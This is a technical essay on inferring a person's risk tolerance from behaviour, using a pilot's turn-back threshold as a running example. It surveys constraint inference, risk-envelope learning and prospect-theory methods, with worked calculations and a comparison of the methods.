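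Taken literally, Roy's rule implies that a pilot who can turn back in perfect safety will do so at any p above zero, so the threshold is zero rather than 1 in 1,000. If turning back means landing on a short, unlit runway with its own 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, the pilot continues whenever p is below 1 in 1,000. The threshold equals the probability of disaster from turning back, and neither b nor L affects it.

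With a fixed disaster level, Roy's rule is the same as maximising expected utility with a utility of 0 below that level and 1 above it. But most utility functions keep rising, and *Risk and Uncertainty* notes that an expected-utility maximiser cannot in general also maximise the probability of some gain. Following the rule can also look like an unstable taste for risk. In *Safety Third*, Pav (2015) showed that whether an investor who uses it favours positive skew (a small chance of an unusually large gain) depends on the length of the investment, the expected return and the return that counts as disastrous.

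A chance constraint fits the pilot's record better. With δ = 1 in 1,000, the pilot refuses anything more dangerous and follows expected value within that limit. We can then infer from the record only that L is at most 999, since a larger L would have made the pilot turn back at a lower risk. For a disaster ten times as bad, the model therefore predicts a range of thresholds, from 1 in 1,000 if L is below about 100 to 1 in 9,991 if L is 999.

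### Telling the two apart

Raising the benefit is the most direct test. If b doubles, a pilot who trades risk against benefit should accept about twice the danger: 1 in 500 under expected value, 1 in 505 under CVaR and 1 in 418 under CPT. A pilot with a fixed limit should still stop at 1 in 1,000. Lowering the benefit is a poor test, because a pilot with a fixed limit can also turn down a permitted risk when the trip isn't worth it.

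*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with the same logic. The shortest route to a destination earns a reward of 10, but an expert always takes a longer one that earns 9. This could be because a spot on the short route is off limits, or because passing it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5. If the reward for the longer route falls to 8, an expert who merely dislikes the spot switches to the short route, which is worth 8.5 after the penalty, while an expert who treats the spot as off limits stays on the longer one.

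Some pilots in Hunter's survey said they would take more risks to get home for Thanksgiving, which describes a trade-off between safety and getting home. But they were reporting intentions, and a pilot could also keep different limits for different kinds of flight. A limit may also come from the regulator. If a pilot turns back at the legal minimum for visibility, that shows what the regulator tolerates, but the pilot's own limit might be looser or stricter.

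### Learning a limit from behaviour

In inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) methods, the analyst takes the reward as known and looks for a constraint that explains why the demonstrator passed up a better option. Liu and colleagues describe the usual loop, in which an algorithm finds the best course of action under the constraints inferred so far, compares it with the demonstrations, and forbids what the demonstrator avoided. The algorithm repeats these steps until its behaviour matches the demonstrations.

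Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) chose the constraints that made the demonstrations most likely. Malik and colleagues extended the approach to continuous movements in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They transferred a constraint learned from a simulated four-legged robot to a different robot and to one with two disabled legs. Two comparison methods never broke the constraint after the transfer but earned less reward than a robot trained with no constraint, so a learned constraint can look safe in such a test simply because it forbids too much.

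More recent work tries to avoid dangerous trial and error. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) train a model of how the system moves, use it to generate variations on the demonstrations that would have earned more reward, and treat these as evidence of what the demonstrator considered off limits. They also use the standard optimisation result that a limit affects the best course of action only where that course reaches it. *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2021) uses the same result to work out where the demonstrations reach a constraint and in which direction it lies. We can therefore learn a lot about the pilot's limit from flights with a danger close to 1 in 1,000, but almost nothing from flights at 1 in 100,000.

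This inference depends on knowing the reward. If the pilot turned back because a crash was worse than the analyst assumed, an ICRL algorithm would infer a limit when the pilot was only making a trade-off. On a single task, a constraint is mathematically interchangeable with a penalty of the right size. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers using this equivalence to include the constraint in the reward and apply ordinary reward inference. That may be simpler, but Liu and colleagues' two routes show what can go wrong when such a penalty is combined with new rewards.

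Even with a known reward, many constraints fit the same demonstrations, and researchers usually prefer the one with the smallest forbidden set. According to *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026), finding that set exactly is intractable, so they use greedy approximations. This preference is awkward for safety because it selects the most permissive limit that fits. If a pilot continues at a risk of 1 in 1,000 and turns back at 1 in 200, any limit in between fits, but the smallest forbidden set puts it just below 1 in 200. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead presents a method for finding a constraint that is, with a chosen level of confidence, at least as tight as the true one.

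### From forbidden states to probabilities

Most ICRL methods infer hard constraints, which the demonstrator never breaks. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) accepts hard constraints for deterministic settings. But every flight has some chance of crashing, so a hard constraint against crashing would forbid all flights.

Gaurav (2025), in *Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations*, distinguishes expected constraints, which cap the average cost over many runs, from probabilistic constraints, which are chance constraints that cap the probability of a run's cost exceeding some level. If costs are never negative, an expected constraint also implies a probabilistic one. For example, if the average cost is at most 0.1, then by Markov's inequality the chance of a cost of 100 or more is at most 1 in 1,000. The true chance may be far lower, so a probabilistic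 limit derived this way can be much looser than the behaviour it came from. Gaurav therefore also developed a method that learns probabilistic constraints directly.

Gaurav tested his method for expected constraints on four small simulated tasks with known constraints. Its mean squared error was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for the method of Malik and colleagues. He then applied it to recordings of real highway traffic and inferred that drivers should keep 60 to 80 metres from the car ahead at 72 km/h and 125 to 150 metres at 144 km/h, a gap of roughly three to four seconds at both speeds. This result is plausible but unconfirmed, because the true constraint for highway driving is unknown.

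It is also a distance, so converting it to p* would require a separate model of how often a three-second gap ends in a collision. Gaurav also did not infer how much risk the drivers tolerated. He set the cap on the average cost by hand, at 0.1 for the highway data, and learned only which situations count as costly.

Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne and colleagues (2025) ran into a related obstacle in *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields*. Starting from the premise that people see safety as a matter of degree, they estimated how risky it is to bring one object near another, such as a cup of water near electronics. They combined seven short videos of one person moving objects around a table with the general knowledge of a language model. They point out that turning such estimates into absolute probabilities would require examples of unsafe behaviour. Safe demonstrations alone can support a ranking of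 situations by risk, but a ranking can't determine p*, which is a position on an absolute scale.

Inferred limits can also fail to transfer when the equipment changes. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, constraint inference recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, a larger set than the failures. Consider a pilot flying up a narrowing valley. The inferred limit would lie where the valley becomes too narrow for the aircraft to turn around, before the mountainside. An aircraft with a tighter turn could safely go further, and one with a wider turn would already be trapped when it reached the limit. Data from the safe flights can't be used to separate the mountainside from the point of no return, because a competent pilot avoids both.

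### Whether to correct the expert's choices

However an operator arrives at 1 in 1,000, it must still decide whether to adopt that figure. If CPT describes the pilot, the threshold reflects the pilot's loss aversion and distorted view of probability, both of which the operator may regard as errors.

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, proposed a correction for a similar problem in decision analysis. Analysts commonly measure a person's utilities with one of two methods. In the certainty equivalence method, the person names a sure outcome that is as good as a given gamble. In the probability equivalence method, the person names the probability at which a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is as good as a sure outcome in between. Under expected utility, the two methods should give the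 same utilities, but in practice they differ systematically. Bleichrodt and colleagues used prospect theory's estimates of probability weighting and loss aversion to remove both effects from the answers, and the two methods then agreed in their experiment.

The pilot's threshold is in effect an answer to a probability equivalence question. Turning back is the sure outcome, getting home is the best one and the crash is the worst. Read through expected utility, it implies that the disaster lies 999 times as far below turning back, in utility, as getting home lies above it. With the distortions removed, the ratio is

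w⁺(0.999) / (2.25 × w⁻(0.001)) = 51.6.

The corrected figure, 51.6, is the value in the CPT calculation above before the last step converted it to 88. The correction omits that step because it does not adjust for the curvature of the utility function. An operator who applies expected utility to the corrected figure gets a threshold of 1 / (1 + 51.6), or about 1 in 53.

| What the operator removes | Threshold |
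|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss aversion only | 1 in 314 |
| Probability weighting only | 1 in 117 |
| Both | 1 in 53 |

The correction makes the limit nearly nineteen times looser. For the disaster that is ten times as bad, it loosens the limit even more, from 1 in 18,600 to 1 in 392.

The argument for correcting is that the operator wants to serve the pilot's goals, and a pilot who treats a 1 in 1,000 chance as if it were more than eight times as large does not serve those goals well.

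But a decision weight reflects how much an outcome counts in a choice, not how likely the person believes it is. The pilot may know that the chance is 1 in 1,000 and still want the worst outcome to count for more than that. Philosophers who defend risk aversion as rational would see no mistake in this. The extra weight may also allow for error in the estimate, which is sensible when the forecast could be wrong, and a correction would remove that allowance. The agreement that Bleichrodt and colleagues achieved between their two methods is good evidence that prospect theory describes how people answer such questions, but it doesn't show that people would want others to act on the corrected answers.

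Another problem is that the correction applies the 1992 medians to one pilot, and its result depends heavily on the weighting function. With Prelec's function for the loss, the corrected threshold would be 1 in 20. If the pilot saw turning back as a loss, it would be 1 in 119. Someone who underweights rare outcomes, as many people did in the movement experiments, would need a correction in the opposite direction. The corrected utilities also imply that, compared with turning back, dying in a crash is only 52 times as bad as getting home tonight is good. Few pilots would agree, and the 1992 parameters probably don't describe those who wouldn't.

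Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend their correction only when the analyst can't resolve the biases in an interactive session with the person. An operator can usually talk to its pilots, so it can show a pilot what the threshold implies, describe the same flight with and without a planned diversion, and ask which choice the pilot stands by. A pilot who then drops the difference has treated it as a mistake, but if the pilot keeps the extra weight on the crash, the operator has a reason to respect it. If they can't talk, the threshold the pilot acted on is the safer default for the kind of flight where the operator observed it, because a mistaken correction would permit up to nineteen times the danger.

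## Methods that infer risk attitudes from demonstrations

To interpret a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the operator had to assume an α of 0.1 for CVaR or use the median parameters of 25 students for cumulative prospect theory (CPT). Several research groups have built algorithms that estimate such values from a person's own behaviour. Some estimate a risk envelope, and others the parameters of prospect theory.

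### Cutting down the risk envelope

A person who minimises a coherent risk measure prepares for the worst probability distribution in a set called their risk envelope. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (Majumdar, Singh and colleagues, 2017) shows how to estimate that envelope without first choosing CVaR or any other formula. The algorithm starts with every possible distribution over the outcomes and uses each observed choice to remove those that cannot be in the person's envelope.

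The same logic works for a pilot's decision to continue or turn back. Suppose continuing costs 0 if all goes well, 10 if the flight ends in a diversion and 100 if it ends in a crash, while turning back costs 3. If the pilot continues, no distribution in the envelope can give continuing an expected cost above 3. With q_d for the probability of a diversion and q_c for that of a crash, every distribution in the envelope satisfies

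10q_d + 100q_c ≤ 3.

This removes every distribution with more than a 3% chance of a crash or more than a 30% chance of a diversion. If the pilot also continues in the same weather when a diversion would cost 20, the maximum chance of a diversion falls to 15%. The maximum chance of a crash falls only if the pilot also continues on a flight where turning back costs less. If turning back costs 2, for example, the maximum falls to 2%.

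A decision to turn back rules out no distributions, because it shows only that at least one distribution in the envelope gives continuing an expected cost of 3 or more, not which one. If the pilot turns back in every recorded decision, an analyst cannot rule out that the pilot plans as if a crash were certain.

Majumdar and colleagues worked with choices on a continuous scale, which can reveal more than a yes or no. Suppose a driver chooses how many car lengths to leave behind another car. If the leader keeps going, the ideal gap is 2, and a gap of u costs (u − 2)². If the leader brakes, the ideal gap is 10 and the cost is (u − 10)². A driver who gives braking a probability of q minimises

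(1 − q)(u − 2)² + q(u − 10)²,

and the best gap is 2 + 8q. If the driver leaves a gap of 4, q must be 25%. At that gap the cost is 36 if the leader brakes and 4 otherwise, so the expected cost is 12. The driver is preparing for the most expensive distribution in the envelope, so none of the others can cost more:

4(1 − q) + 36q ≤ 12, which gives q ≤ 25%.

The cut removes every distribution in which the probability of braking is above 25%. If the leader actually brakes 10% of the time, the driver is preparing for it to brake two and a half times as often.

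With more outcomes or more complicated actions, many distributions may make the observed action optimal. The algorithm uses linear programming, a fast way to maximise a quantity under linear constraints, to find the one among them with the highest expected cost, and removes every distribution whose expected cost is higher than that. In a driving game that Majumdar and colleagues built, each calculation took about a tenth of a second.

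### What the cuts can and cannot reveal

Before any cuts, the estimated envelope contains every distribution, so the model predicts that the person will always prepare for the worst outcome. Each cut can only shrink the envelope. If the person minimises a coherent risk measure and the analyst has the costs right, the estimate errs towards too much caution.

Singh and colleagues proved that, with enough varied demonstrations and costs of a suitable shape, the algorithm eventually predicts the person's actions exactly. In a simulation with three outcomes, the estimated envelope was close to the true one after about 20 choices.

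But a method can predict the actions exactly without finding the true envelope. In the driving example, the two possible costs are equal at a gap of 6. A driver who thinks the chance of braking is between 40% and 60% will choose that gap, and so will one who thinks it could be anything from 0% to 100%. The resulting inequality is 16 ≤ 16, which doesn't rule out any probability of braking.

The algorithm also can't restore a distribution it has removed. If the driver who left a gap of 4 became more cautious and started leaving 5, the new choice would imply a probability of 37.5%, which the first cut had already ruled out. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle a person whose attitude changes during the demonstrations.

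### When the costs are also unknown

An analyst usually doesn't know the costs either. Majumdar and colleagues treat the cost as a weighted sum of measurable features, such as the distance to the car ahead or how sharply the driver accelerates. The weights and the probabilities in the envelope are both unknown. The conditions for an optimal action multiply these unknowns together, so they cannot be found with a linear program.

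The method treats each product of an outcome's probability and a feature's weight as a single unknown. If two outcomes have probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 and two features have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the four unknowns are 0.28, 0.12, 0.42 and 0.18.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Outcome 2 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Sum | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |

The algorithm estimates the four products, then sums them to get the probabilities and the weights. The weights can add up to 1 because, under a coherent risk measure, multiplying every cost by the same number doesn't change any choices.

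The separation is approximate, because the linear program doesn't require the four numbers to be products of two probabilities and two weights. Singh and colleagues suggest checking how close the estimated table is to a true table of products, and whether different corners of the estimated set give similar feature weights. In a simulation with 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered tightly around the true ones.

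An analyst who recovered the costs and the envelope separately could change one and keep the other. For example, the analyst could keep a pilot's envelope and work out what the pilot would do if a crash were ten times as bad.

### Decisions in sequence

Drivers make a stream of decisions and plan for events that mostly don't happen. Majumdar and colleagues divide each short period into a "prepare" phase, before the lead car acts, and a "react" phase afterwards. A cautious driver drops back during the prepare phase so that it will be easy to react.

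An observer sees how the driver reacted to what the leader did, but not how the driver would have reacted to other actions. If the driver looks ahead to only one event, the algorithm can compute the unobserved reactions, because the plan has no uncertainty left once the leader has acted. If the driver looks ahead to two events, each unobserved reaction includes a plan for the next event, and the calculation becomes intractable.

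Singh and colleagues therefore replaced the cuts with a statistical fit. They fixed the directions of the envelope's faces in advance and estimated only how far in each face sits. For four manoeuvres, they used eight faces, which set a minimum and maximum probability for each manoeuvre. In the model, the driver chooses from 15 typical patterns of steering and acceleration taken from their own driving, and the chance of choosing a pattern falls exponentially as its risk rises. The algorithm finds the probability limits and cost weights that make the observed driving most likely. It assesses risk one event at a time, working backwards, as a time-consistent risk measure requires.

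A single mistaken choice by the driver can lead the original algorithm to remove part of the true envelope. The statistical method tolerates such mistakes, but it lacks the original's guarantee that the estimate errs on the side of caution.

### The driving study

Singh and colleagues tested the statistical method on ten people in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Participants had to follow an "erratic driver" as closely as possible without colliding. Every 1.5 seconds, this driver did nothing, accelerated, braked or changed lanes, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. Participants knew the four manoeuvres and the 1.5-second interval, but not the probabilities. After about a minute of practice, they drove for one minute to train the model and another minute to test it.

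The baseline was a risk-neutral model that used the same cost features but minimised expected cost under the true probabilities. The risk-sensitive model predicted following distance better for all ten people, reducing each person's average error by between 2.6% and 22.0%, with a mean of about 11%. It also predicted relative speed along the road better for nine of the ten.

The largest improvement was for the most cautious driver, who stayed about six car lengths back on average. This driver's envelope gave braking a probability of roughly 0.5 to 0.85, compared with a true probability of 0.3. At one point the cars came close together and the driver braked. The risk-sensitive model had given braking a probability of about 0.89, while the risk-neutral model favoured paths that closed the gap further. The risk-sensitive model did worse in a few places, but the cars were then five or six lengths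 apart, so errors mattered less. Singh and colleagues attribute those errors to slight overfitting.

The smallest improvement was for a driver who stayed about three car lengths back and whose envelope showed no particular bias. This is expected for a risk-neutral driver, because the risk-neutral model is a special case of the risk-sensitive one.

Another driver's envelope is harder to interpret. This driver often braked early to keep a safe distance, yet the envelope gave a very low probability to the leader braking and a wide range of probabilities to the leader accelerating. Singh and colleagues interpret this as ambiguity aversion. The penalty for being too close had a weight of 0.19 in the risk-neutral model, two and a half times its weight in the risk-sensitive model, so an analyst who assumed risk neutrality would conclude that this driver cared much more about keeping a distance than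 the risk-sensitive model implies.

The test minute was separate from the training minute, so the better predictions are good evidence against the risk-neutral model with the true probabilities. They are weaker evidence about risk attitudes, because the drivers never learned those probabilities. A risk-neutral driver who believed that the leader braked 60% of the time would also keep a long way back. A fairer comparison would have used a risk-neutral model that could estimate each driver's beliefs.

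The most cautious driver's envelope gives another reason to suspect mistaken beliefs. CVaR's envelope always contains the true distribution, because CVaR adds caution to correct probabilities. This driver's envelope excluded it because the lowest probability for braking was well above the true 0.3, so CVaR's kind of caution about known odds can't explain the driver's behavior.

Predictions of sideways position also improved by about 11% on average, although Singh and colleagues say most of the risk came from the leader accelerating and braking. The sideways errors were small under both models, between 0.19 and 0.42 metres, so the percentages may mean little. But they could also mean that some of the improvement came from a more flexible model rather than a better account of risk.

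### An earlier game with a rare event

Majumdar and colleagues had tested the original algorithm on a simpler game with a joystick. The leader changed its movement every two seconds, and an on-screen timer counted down to each change. Because the leader had only a 2.5% chance of slowing down, the game resembled the problem of rare disasters more closely than the later study did.

The most cautious participant dropped back just before each change and closed up again afterwards. From this behavior, the algorithm inferred an envelope concentrated on high probabilities of the leader slowing down. However, the practice phase with a moving leader had only about 30 changes, so a participant would typically have seen the leader slow down once or not at all. The envelope is therefore unlikely to reflect a settled attitude to risks whose probabilities the participant knew.

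The risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better than the risk-neutral model for eight of the ten participants, by about 30% at best. For one participant, its error was about twice as large (11.6 compared with 5.6). This person's estimated envelope still covered almost every possible distribution, and Majumdar and colleagues suggest that the algorithm needed more data. This can happen when a method starts from the most cautious model and relies on cuts to correct it.

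### From an envelope to a threshold

Neither driving study tested CPT as a competing model or described its participants as professional drivers. Each game also kept the probabilities fixed, so deriving a safety threshold from the results requires another assumption.

Suppose the most cautious simulator driver followed a leader who braked only 3% of the time. If the driver believes that braking has a probability of 50% to 85% and doesn't update that belief, the envelope doesn't change. If the driver instead multiplies the true probability by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.8, the new range is 5% to 8.5%. Both explanations fit the original data equally well, but the first implies far more caution with the new leader. To infer p*, an experimenter would need to vary the probability of disaster and tell participants what it was.

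### Learning a prospect-theory value function

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, take the rewards as known and infer how the person values them. Their model of the person is based on Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from experience how good each action is. It keeps an estimate, Q, of the long-run value of each action in each state. After each action, it calculates the surprise

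y = reward received + discounted value of the best next action − Q,

and moves Q a small step in the direction of y. Good surprises raise the estimate and bad ones lower it, and with enough experience it settles on the expected value.

A risk-sensitive agent moves Q by v(y) instead of y, where v can be the value function from prospect theory. A disappointment then lowers the estimate more than an equal pleasant surprise raises it. For example, suppose an action pays 100 or nothing with equal probability, v is linear apart from loss aversion, and λ is 2.25. The estimate settles where the two effects balance:

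0.5(100 − Q) = 0.5 × 2.25 × Q,

which gives Q = 31. An ordinary Q-learning agent would value the same action at 50. Because v applies to surprises, the agent's current estimate serves as the reference point.

The model uses prospect theory's value function but omits its general probability weighting. That weighting accounts for much of the CPT pilot's caution about rare disasters, so an analyst who fitted the model to such a pilot would have to explain that part of it with a larger λ or a different exponent.

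### Fitting the value function to behaviour

To estimate the value function, Ratliff and Mazumdar start with a guess at its parameters and calculate the Q-values of an agent with those parameters. They assume the agent usually, but not always, chooses actions with high Q-values. The algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the probability of the observed actions, adjusts the parameters to make those actions more likely, and repeats. Because the algorithm can get stuck on a poor answer, they run it from several random guesses and keep the best result.

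The standard value function has an infinite slope at the reference point when its exponent is below 1, which causes numerical problems. Ratliff and Mazumdar shift each side of the curve slightly to remove the infinite slope. The modified function has almost the same shape, and the algorithm runs faster and more reliably with it.

They first tested the method on simulated agents moving around a grid with rewards and penalties. With 1,000 recorded journeys per agent, the fitted models almost exactly reproduced the agents' choices. For prospect-theory agents, the total variation distance between the real and fitted policies (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions) averaged between 0.01 and 0.05.

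In another test, the simulated agent had a prospect-theory value function, but the algorithm was set to fit an exponential one. The average distance rose from 0.015 to 0.054, but the fitted model still reproduced the agent's most likely path across the grid. An analyst who compared only the most likely paths would therefore have no reason to prefer prospect theory, even with 10,000 journeys from an agent that followed it.

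### Simulated passengers

The other example in the 2017 paper concerns passengers of a ride-sharing company in Washington, D.C. When demand is high, the company multiplies its normal fare. Every three minutes, a passenger can take the ride at the current price or wait for a lower one, but the trip becomes less satisfying as time passes, and eventually the passenger has to take it.

Ratliff and Mazumdar used data collected in November 2016 to estimate how prices change. They grouped the price multipliers into four levels, from 1.0 to 2.2. The chance that a fare would be at the same level three minutes later was 88% for the normal level and 55% for the top level. They also took travel times from company data, for a trip that usually took about 40 minutes.

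The ride example used real prices and simulated passengers. Passengers with greater loss aversion were more likely to take the ride immediately, and the algorithm closely reproduced their choices. The example shows that the method can work with realistic prices, but it provides no evidence that real passengers follow prospect theory. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019) left this example out of the journal version and kept only the grid.

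They also fixed the reference point at zero surprise and left estimating it as an open problem. That assumption could be wrong for a pilot who sees turning back as a loss, and the error would be large, because the reference point alone can more than triple the threshold under CPT.

Singh and colleagues criticise Ratliff and Mazumdar's method because the analyst must choose the risk measure and the form of the value function in advance, and because it re-solves the agent's whole decision problem at every step. Ratliff and Mazumdar respond that their parameters can be interpreted directly as loss aversion and risk sensitivity. A risk envelope can represent any coherent risk attitude, but it has no parameter for loss aversion. Filippo Lazzati and Alberto Maria Metelli also take the rewards as known, but infer a utility function.

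### Drivers who respond to each other

The leader in the simulator ignored the person following it. In real traffic, drivers respond to one another, so a driver may make a bold move because they believe the other will give way.

In *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios based on Cumulative Prospect Theory*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019) used recordings of real drivers merging at a roundabout to estimate the drivers' utility function together with CPT's value and weighting functions. The fitted model predicted decisions better than a rule based on the time left before a collision. It did about as well as a neural network and needed much less training data. Neither alternative is a risk-sensitive objective, so the study doesn't show whether CPT describes the drivers better than CVaR would.

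In *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2021) added a model of how people reason about each other. A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several decision-makers. At the lowest level of reasoning, a player follows a simple rule. At each higher level, a player chooses the best response to a player one level below. Each player evaluates the possible outcomes with CPT.

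Their algorithm estimates the players' rewards, levels of reasoning and risk parameters from how they interact. In a simulated navigation task, it recovered the rewards more accurately than a risk-neutral method. Because the simulated players followed the model that the algorithm was fitting, the experiment tested the algorithm but not the theory.

### Choosing what to ask

The methods so far learn from whatever the person happens to do, and many of those choices, such as flights with risks far below a pilot's threshold, reveal little. An analyst who can pick the situations could learn much more from each choice. If p* is known to lie between 0% and 10%, ten questions that each halve the range would locate it to within 0.01 percentage points.

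*Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rui Chen and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to the risk envelope. Its method selects events likely to reveal parts of the envelope's boundary that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. In the two-outcome driving example, an analyst who had found the envelope's highest probability of braking would next look for a situation in which the driver fares worse if the leader does not brake. That situation could reveal the lowest probability of braking. The estimates converged faster and varied less between runs than estimates from randomly chosen demonstrations.

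Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, ask the person to show the best policy in a series of environments, each of which can depend on the earlier answers. They assume that the person minimises a distortion risk measure and that the analyst has a finite list of candidates that includes it. The method identifies the measure given enough random questions, and in simulations carefully designed questions identified it much faster.

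These methods suit a simulator or an interview better than real dangerous work, because it would be wrong to send a pilot into cloud just to find out where they would turn back. They may also rely too heavily on each answer. Tversky and Kahneman's students often valued the same gamble differently in two sessions, and a single careless answer can send the halving procedure to the wrong half of the range, so that every later question is about the wrong probabilities.

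### Inferring a distribution of rewards

Standard IRL estimates one reward for each action in each state, even if the real reward varies. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper by Feiyang Wu, Ye Zhao and Anqi Wu for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, estimates a distribution of rewards instead. It compares the whole distribution of total rewards under the learned policy with the demonstrator's, and penalises the learned policy wherever the demonstrator has a better chance of exceeding a given total.

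The method can produce risk-sensitive behaviour, but the analyst fixes the risk measure in advance. If the analyst chooses the wrong one, the error has to appear in the estimated rewards, as in ordinary IRL.

### What each method needs

The methods differ most in what the analyst must already know.

| Method | Analyst supplies | Method estimates | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majumdar and colleagues; Singh and colleagues | Possible events and cost features | Risk envelope and cost weights | Ten people in each of two driving games |
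| Ratliff and Mazumdar | Rewards, probabilities and reference point | Loss aversion and curvature | Simulated agents |
| Sun and colleagues | CPT as the form of the model | Utility, value and weighting functions | Recordings of real drivers |
| Tian and colleagues | CPT and a model of reasoning | Rewards, reasoning level and risk parameters | Simulated players |
| Rui Chen and colleagues | Possible events and costs | Risk envelope | Simulated choices |
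| Cheng and colleagues | A list of candidate attitudes | Cost function, distortion measure and discount factor | Simulated choices |
| Feiyang Wu and colleagues | Risk measure | Distribution of rewards | Neurobehavioural data and simulated robots |

Researchers can check whether an algorithm recovers the risk attitudes of simulated agents, because those attitudes are known, but simulated agents usually obey the algorithm's own assumptions. Real drivers may not, and their true attitudes are unknown, so researchers can check only how well the model predicts their behavior. Singh and colleagues could have tested recovery on real drivers by measuring each driver's risk attitude separately, for instance with choices between gambles with stated probabilities, and comparing it with the envelope.

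An operator who wants to infer a pilot's threshold would have trouble using either main approach. The envelope method requires many decisions made under the same probabilities, but the weather changes those probabilities from flight to flight. Ratliff and Mazumdar's method allows the probabilities to differ, but the analyst must first put a number on how bad the pilot would consider a crash.

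## Why behaviour alone does not fix the risk attitude

Methods that infer a pilot's risk attitude must take something else about the pilot as given, such as the rewards or the probabilities, because a cautious choice can have several causes. Suppose three pilots each continue a flight when the chance of disaster, estimated from accident records, is 1 in 1,000 or less, and turn back when it is higher. All three value getting home at 1.

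The fearful pilot thinks a crash is 999 times as bad as getting home is good, believes the records and maximises expected value. The pessimistic pilot also maximises expected value, but thinks a crash is 99 times as bad and believes the danger is always ten times what the records show. The risk-averse pilot also thinks a crash is 99 times as bad, but believes the records and minimises conditional value at risk (CVaR) with α = 0.1.

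| | Fearful | Pessimistic | Risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed threshold | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Threshold if the benefit doubles | 1 in 500 | 1 in 505 | 1 in 505 |
| Threshold once the pilot accepts the records | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Limit for a risk-neutral operator that shares the pilot's view of a crash | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

Doubling the benefit hardly distinguishes the fearful pilot from the others, and it doesn't distinguish the pessimistic pilot from the risk-averse one at all. CVaR with α = 0.1 multiplies a small chance of a crash by ten, as the pessimistic pilot does, and risk envelopes mix belief with attitude in the same way. Yet the limit an operator should set can differ by a factor of ten depending on the pilot.

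### Boldness and skill

A bold choice is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the records show that 1 in 200 flights in certain weather ends in disaster, and a highly skilled pilot flies on. If this pilot's own chance of disaster is 1 in 2,000, the choice shows only that p* is at least 1 in 2,000. An analyst relying on the records would conclude that p* is at least 1 in 200. If an operator then made 1 in 200 the limit for everyone, it would expose average pilots to ten times the risk the expert had accepted.

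An overconfident pilot leaves the same record as a skilled one. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a range of biases to see how they affect reward inference. One was the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over chance events. They modelled it by raising each probability to a power n and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With n = 2, an average pilot treats a danger of 1 in 200 as about 1 in 40,000 and flies on, as does the skilled pilot, who judges the risk correctly.

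### Choices that depend on past earnings

Even with known rewards and probabilities, an observer can misread a person whose attitude to the next gamble depends on how the day has gone so far. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, model an agent that chooses its policy to maximise

E[U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H)],

where r₁ to r_H are the rewards at each step and U is a utility function of their total, whose curvature represents the agent's risk attitude.

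Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a person who can take €50 for certain or a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to take the €50 if they have earned nothing so far, and to gamble if they already have €1,000. Square-root utility produces this pattern if the gamble pays off half the time. For someone with nothing, taking the €50 has a utility of 7.07 and the gamble has an expected utility of 6.12. For someone with €1,000, the values are 32.40 and 32.77. Standard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that a choice depends only on the current state, so if the state leaves out past earnings, the same person seems to behave inconsistently.

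To see whether people behave this way, Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their laboratory how they would play a game with five moves and four levels. At each move, a player could take a safe payment, try to climb or take a risky payment. The safe payment was €30 at the starting level and €500 at the top. Trying to climb paid nothing and had a 1 in 3 chance of success. The risky payment was twice the safe one but carried a 1 in 5 chance of dropping a level. Participants knew all the rewards and probabilities. Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned.

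This is evidence against models that ignore past earnings, though it comes from a small group describing what they would do. It doesn't favour expected utility over the alternatives, because someone who minimised the CVaR of total losses could also change their choice after a good start, as could someone who followed prospect theory and counted gains and losses from the start of the game.

### One behaviour, many utilities

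Lazzati and Metelli then asked how much behaviour reveals about U when the analyst already knows the reward. If someone with no earnings takes €50 over an even chance of €150, the choice shows only that U(50) is at least half of U(150), with U(0) set to zero. Square-root utility satisfies this, and so does U(x) = ln(1 + x), which is more risk-averse. If the chance of winning rises to 60%, a person with square-root utility gambles, while a person with logarithmic utility still takes the €50.

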